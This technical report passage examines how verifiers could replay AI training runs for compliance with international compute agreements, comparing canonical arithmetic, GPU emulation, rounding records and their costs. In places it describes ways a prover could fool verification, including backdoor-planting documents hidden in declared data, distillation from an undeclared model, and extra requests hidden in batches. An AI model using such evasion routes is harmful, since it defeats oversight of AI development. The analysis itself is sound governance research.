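A forbidden program replays just as exactly as a permitted one, so the verifier still has to read the code, count the operations and test the finished model. It also has to look for code and data designed to fool a partial replay, and Baker and colleagues list tests for these as research still to be done.

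Even a run that follows the technical rules may not serve the purpose of the agreement. For example, a limit on the number of operations would do little good if developers learned to train a dangerous model within that limit.

#### What the data is

A hash identifies the exact bytes of a dataset but cannot confirm that the prover described them accurately. If a prover describes a file as ordinary web pages but has added documents that plant a backdoor, the replay will use the same documents and produce the same weights. Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit can detect backdoors that come from undisclosed data, which is true if auditors replay the steps that used that data. But if the harmful documents are in the published data, someone has to find them among 400 billion tokens.

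The origin of the data also matters. A prover could generate training text with a powerful, undeclared model, then train a smaller, permitted model on that text. The smaller model's training run would pass every check, even though much of the model's ability came from computation the verifier never saw.

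## The performance penalty compared with the alternatives

A canonical arithmetic slows every step of the prover's run so that the verifier can replay some of those steps on its own chips. The verifier could instead reproduce the prover's rounding in software, follow a record of it, or tolerate differences in the results. These methods restrict the prover's choice of arithmetic less, but none yet gives an exact check of large-scale training across chips from different makers.

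### Emulating the prover's chips

With emulation, the prover trains on its own hardware with its usual number formats and kernels. The verifier writes a program that imitates that hardware's rounding bit for bit and runs it on any computer it trusts, even a slow one.

The most complete emulator so far is the one in Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which predicts the results of NVIDIA GPUs running a finished language model. It runs on ordinary processors. For each layer, it has to reproduce:

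- the order in which the library's kernel adds blocks of products
- the cutting of digits inside each matrix instruction
- the chip's built-in approximations, which it looks up in recorded tables
- each multiplication and addition that the compiler fused
- each point at which the GPU shortens a result to bfloat16

cuBLAS's rules for picking a kernel are secret, so Cankaya used a query function in the library to find which kernel it would pick for each matrix shape, and stored the results in a catalog. A catalog of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes, and its kernels follow just four patterns of addition.

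The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, the emulator matched an A100, an L40, an L40S and an H100 bit for bit. At 8,000 tokens, the comparison covered about 370 million intermediate values. The emulator also matched 71 million values from the attention block on an A100, and a pass through all 36 layers for two short inputs.

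The exception was the H100 with inputs of fewer than 250 tokens. For these, cuBLAS sometimes uses a proprietary family of kernels called nvjet, whose order of addition isn't built into the emulator. With 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the results of one matrix multiplication differed. Cankaya expects that outside testing could reveal nvjet's order of addition too.

Badash and colleagues built a narrower tool, Hawkeye, which reproduces only matrix multiplication. It covers three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats (16-bit floating point, bfloat16 and 8-bit floating point), and it matched the hardware on 100,000 random pairs of small matrices. The researchers leave connecting it to the other operations of a real model to future work. Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, while an H100 takes about a third of a millisecond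 at a realistic speed. The researchers have not yet optimized the program and suggest a version that runs on GPUs with integer arithmetic.

#### What is missing for training

Cankaya's emulator covers only inference. In training, the backward pass and the all-reduce may use atomic additions, whose order depends on timing. The H100 version of FlashAttention uses them for gradients in some code paths, and so do some normalization kernels. No emulator can predict an order that changes from run to run, so the prover would first have to switch to deterministic kernels. The verifier would then have to emulate every kernel in the backward pass, the optimizer and the sums across the network. No published emulator appears to do this for a whole training step.

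The amount of arithmetic in training is another problem. For inference, Cankaya estimates that 3 server processors could recompute 3,200 randomly chosen requests per day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The extra work of emulation would raise this to at least 30 processors. One training step for a model that size, with Open-1B's usual 4.7 million tokens, takes about as much arithmetic as 2,400 of those requests.

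### Recording or tolerating the differences

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method, in which the prover computes in 64-bit floating point, rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, and records how it rounded. Two GPUs' 64-bit results differ only in their last few digits, so they usually round to the same 32-bit number.

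When rounding to whole numbers, for example, this fails if the prover's GPU gets 7.4999999 and the verifier's gets 7.5000001, because one rounds to 7 and the other to 8. The prover therefore records "down" for this value, and the verifier also rounds down. But if the prover also recorded "down" for 7.0000001, a verifier who got 6.9999999 would wrongly round down to 6. So the prover records a direction only when its result is far enough from a whole number.

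Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA GPU models. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of GPUs produced identical weights.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed record per training step | 91 to 96 MB | 18 to 20 MB |
| Values per step where the verifier needed the record | About 25 | About 21 |

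Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with the method, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The records would be enormous for a large run. Each step of the GPT-2 test covered 512 tokens, so the record took about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes of records, roughly a thousand times the size of its checkpoints. A model larger than GPT-2 would need even more per token.

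The method also works only if results from different chips differ by much less than one rounding step. That holds for 64-bit arithmetic, but AI chips train fastest with matrix units, and matrix units from two makers can return 0 and −0.25 for the same inputs. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips for future work. Srivastava and Boneh later helped develop Hawkeye, which needs no record of rounding decisions.

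A verifier can also accept any result that is close enough. This has no performance penalty for the prover, but it can miss some changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* measured this for trained models by replaying an A100's work on an H100. When the prover had used a different method of compressing the weights, the mismatch was 21 to 27 times as large as the normal difference between the two GPUs, so a verifier would notice. When the prover had used a different batch size, the mismatch was only 3 to 8 percent larger than normal. A prover could therefore hide extra requests in its batches.

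### A cost model

Let an ordinary training run cost 1. Under a canonical arithmetic, the run costs s times as much, and the verifier replays a share f of it at the same slower speed:

cost with a standard = s · (1 + f)

With emulation, the prover pays only the overhead d of making its own run repeatable. The verifier pays e times the normal cost for the share that it replays:

cost with emulation = 1 + d + e · f

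The two are equal when

e = (s · (1 + f) − 1 − d) / f

If the standard adds 40 percent (s = 1.4), determinism adds 2 percent (d = 0.02) and the replay covers one-thousandth of the run (f = 0.001), emulation has the lower overhead as long as e is below about 380. If s is instead 5.2, the slowdown Gensyn measured for Open-1B on six nodes, that limit rises to about 4,200.

#### How much the verifier replays

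The result depends heavily on f. If the verifier replays 300 random steps of a run as long as Open-1B, f is 0.0037. With s = 1.4, the limit for e then falls to about 100. But with checkpoints as far apart as Open-1B's, the verifier would have to emulate about 16 percent of the run to reach those steps, which would lower the limit to about 4.

Emulation therefore works best with very small samples and a saved state right before each one. The prover doesn't have to store all these states. Since its run is repeatable, it can recompute the state before a chosen step at normal speed, and the verifier can check that state against the hash the prover published during training.

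The verifier can also check less than a whole step. A typical step of Open-1B adds up the gradients of 288 small batches. If the prover had published a hash for each batch, the verifier could emulate one batch and check the remaining additions separately, which is much less work.

#### How slow emulation is

There is no measured value of e for training, but published speeds give a rough idea. The table shows how long the arithmetic would take for one typical step of the ordinary PyTorch version of Open-1B, counting all of it as matrix multiplication.

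| Machine | Time for one step | Time compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, running the original kernels | 2 minutes | 1 |
| One large server processor, at the speed Cankaya assumes | 9 hours | 250 |
| Apple M4 Pro, at Hawkeye's measured speed | 7 months | 140,000 |

The value of e is the last column multiplied by the machine's hourly cost relative to an H100's. If the server processor cost as much per hour as the H100, e would be 250, which is below the limit of 380. The processor is probably cheaper, which would make e lower still. But its speed in the table assumes that emulation takes ten times as long as ordinary arithmetic, and Cankaya says the true factor is likely to be at least that. Hawkeye's speed was measured, and it puts e above the limit. Even if an hour on the Apple processor cost only a hundredth as much as an hour on an H100, e would be about 1,400. On current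 evidence, it's unclear whether emulation would be better than a standard with a 40 percent overhead, but it could well be better than one that makes training five times slower.

If the verifier can get the same chips as the prover, it doesn't need to emulate them, and e is about 1. In that case, performance alone can hardly justify a canonical arithmetic. But the verifier may not trust those chips, since Cankaya treats every chip that a party did not make domestically as untrusted, even after inspection. Cankaya's design still uses such chips for the heavy computation in the replay, with a simpler, trusted device for the security-critical parts. If the verifier gives the untrusted chip the inputs but not the declared result, a rigged chip can't reproduce a false declared result unless it already has that result. The verifier could also spot-check the chip by emulating a few of its calculations.

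#### The overhead of repeatable training

The 2 percent for d comes from NVIDIA's Megatron Core, and other software has higher overheads. Xia and colleagues measured overheads of 9 to 13 percent when fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 steps they replayed matched bit for bit.

The tests by Rhyner and colleagues imply that d can be higher still. On larger inputs, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training, but only 0.59 to 0.89 times as long as 16-bit training in PyTorch's deterministic mode. If both ranges are right, deterministic mode added more than a third to the training time in at least one setup. One likely reason is that the deterministic version of one comparison program used a different attention kernel. With d = 0.35 and s = 1.4, emulation would have the smaller performance penalty only while e stayed below about 50.

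A developer that already trains deterministically to make debugging easier pays nothing extra for d. DeepSeek did this with its V4 model.

#### The choice of baseline

The slowdown s is the time a run takes under the standard divided by the time it would otherwise take, so it depends on what the standard is compared with. In the table, d is 0.02 and f is 0.001.

| Training under the standard | Compared with | s | Emulation is cheaper while e is below |
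|---|---|---|---|
| CertiSum, larger inputs | The same 4-bit training without exact sums | 1.12 to 1.61 | 100 to 590 |
| CertiSum, larger inputs | Ordinary 16-bit training | 0.81 to 1.00 | Never cheaper |
| CertiSum, smaller inputs, several chips sharing each layer | Ordinary 16-bit training | 1.05 to 1.36 | 30 to 340 |
| Open-1B's 8-bit recipe, six nodes | Ordinary 16-bit training | 5.2 | 4,200 |
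| Open-1B's 8-bit recipe, one node | Ordinary 16-bit training | 6.8 | 5,800 |
| Gensyn's 16-bit kernels, one node | Ordinary 16-bit training | 12.2 | 11,200 |

The fair baseline is the fastest training of the same quality that the prover would do without an agreement. For CertiSum, that is the baseline in the first row if the prover would otherwise train in 4 bits, and ordinary 16-bit training if not.

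The table does not account for any reduction in model quality. Open-1B ended with a clearly higher loss than the 16-bit version, so a prover using that recipe would need more training to catch up, if it could catch up at all.

The cost of electricity rises less than the running time. Donaghy and colleagues report that their GPUs drew only about half of their maximum power, because slow kernels left much of each chip idle. The prover would still have to own or rent the chips for about five times as long.

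### What the parties would accept

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. These figures refer to added equipment, but slower training affects the budget similarly, because a prover whose training takes 40 percent longer needs 40 percent more chips to finish on time.

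By that measure, CertiSum's best result is slightly over the 10 percent limit if the prover would otherwise train in 4 bits, and Open-1B's method is far over it. Emulation would meet the limit with d = 0.02 and f = 0.001 if e were below 80. Megatron Core's overhead alone exceeds the 1 percent target, unless the prover would train deterministically anyway.

The limits are one researcher's estimate, and Cankaya adds that a much larger penalty would be sensible if it prevented a catastrophe. If the purpose of an agreement is to slow AI development, a penalty that affects both sides equally might not be a problem. CertiSum sometimes runs a multiplication a second time to check that the first was exact, so a treaty that limits the number of operations in a training run should specify whether such checks count.

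#### Is it practical to control the whole software stack?

The percentages apply only if exact replay works, and there is a serious argument that it won't work across a whole industry. Every component has to be deterministic, including the framework, math libraries, communication software, autotuner, custom kernels and data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, and suppliers control much of the code. Any update can change the bits, so developers must either freeze their software or retest it after every update. This burden falls on honest developers as much as on cheaters, and it gives both a reason to move their work to undeclared chips.

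DeepSeek's kernels for V4 are the best evidence that a frontier developer's software can run deterministically, although DeepSeek had full control over that software. CertiSum produced matching results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, but only in a short test. No one has yet shown matching results across chip makers at the scale of V4.

According to Rhyner and colleagues, CertiSum replaces only a framework's matrix multiplication, attention, gradient sums and weight-update procedure. The remaining operations still have to give identical results on every chip.

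The methods restrict software changes to different degrees. A prescribed order prevents developers from changing how their kernels group additions, but exact sums allow it. With emulation, the prover can change its kernels, but the verifier has to update its emulator whenever a change affects rounding. In Cankaya's tests on A100s, upgrading NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values, but upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 did not.

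### Who pays and who gains

A penalty that differs between the parties is harder to accept than one that they share. Each choice of arithmetic favors the owners of certain chips:

| Arithmetic in the standard | Who keeps most of their speed | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|
| The H100's 16-bit floating-point rules | Owners of NVIDIA's H100 and B200 | Everyone with other makers' chips |
| Exact sums of 4-bit numbers | Owners of chips with fast 4-bit units, such as the B200 and AMD's MI350X | Owners of chips without such units |
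| 8-bit integers | Owners of chips with fast integer units, such as the B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910B3 | Owners of NVIDIA's B300 |
| 32-bit floating point in a fixed order, without matrix units | Nobody | Everyone |

If NVIDIA's arithmetic became the norm, other chipmakers would have to copy its rounding in their next designs, which takes years, or sell chips that run compliant training slowly. A Chinese developer cut off from NVIDIA's best chips by export controls would have to follow the arithmetic of hardware it couldn't buy, so China would have little reason to sign an agreement based on that standard. An exact-sum standard is easier to defend as neutral because it specifies a mathematical result instead of one company's circuits. The choice of number format still matters, though, because some chips lack fast units for the chosen format.

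Gensyn's rule is that every machine adopts the behavior of the least capable one, so the party with the most limited chips would determine what everyone else gives up. If that party's chips had no usable matrix units for the chosen format, everyone would incur the penalty in the last row of the table.

Emulation lets each side keep its own chips and arithmetic, but an American verifier would first have to work out the Ascend's rules, while a Chinese verifier could start from the published models of NVIDIA's and AMD's matrix units.

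#### Disclosure

To emulate a chip, the verifier has to know how the chip rounds, but can learn this by testing it, without the manufacturer's help. According to Badash and colleagues, Hawkeye then needs only the identity of the GPU that did the calculation. Rounding rules probably reveal little of commercial value about a chip's design.

Verification is harder if the prover uses chips that it doesn't sell abroad. The prover could lend the verifier a chip for testing, or write a description of the chip's arithmetic. A false description would usually harm the prover, because honest training steps would fail the replay. But the verifier should be suspicious of strange exceptions in the described rules, which could be there to make false results pass.

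Exact repetition also requires the prover to disclose more about the run. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* requires the batch size at every pass through the model, as well as the hardware and software details that have to match. An exact-sum standard would let the prover keep the GPU model, the software versions and the division of work secret, since none of them would affect the result.

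This secrecy has a disadvantage for the verifier. When rounding differs between setups, the results contain evidence of the hardware and software that produced them. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could even require kernels whose results depend on something the verifier wants to check, such as the batch size. With exact sums, one chip and a thousand chips return the same bits, so the verifier needs other evidence of how many the prover used.

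#### Time to deploy

Cankaya wants a verification system that parties can add to existing data centers within weeks or months. A canonical arithmetic is unlikely to meet that schedule, because the parties would have to negotiate the annex, write kernels for each type of chip, and test them before the first compliant run. Training in 4 bits would also need recent chips to run at a good speed.

Most of what emulation needs already exists for inference on NVIDIA GPUs, but someone would first have to build the missing parts for training. Replay on the prover's own type of chip could start soonest, because it needs only deterministic software and good records.

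Verifiers can also use emulation, or replay on the same type of chip, to check a run that predates the agreement, if the run was repeatable and the developer kept its checkpoints, data and software. A canonical arithmetic applies only to runs that used it from the start. Governments that may later want to verify today's models could ask developers to train deterministically and keep these records now, before governments agree on a standard.
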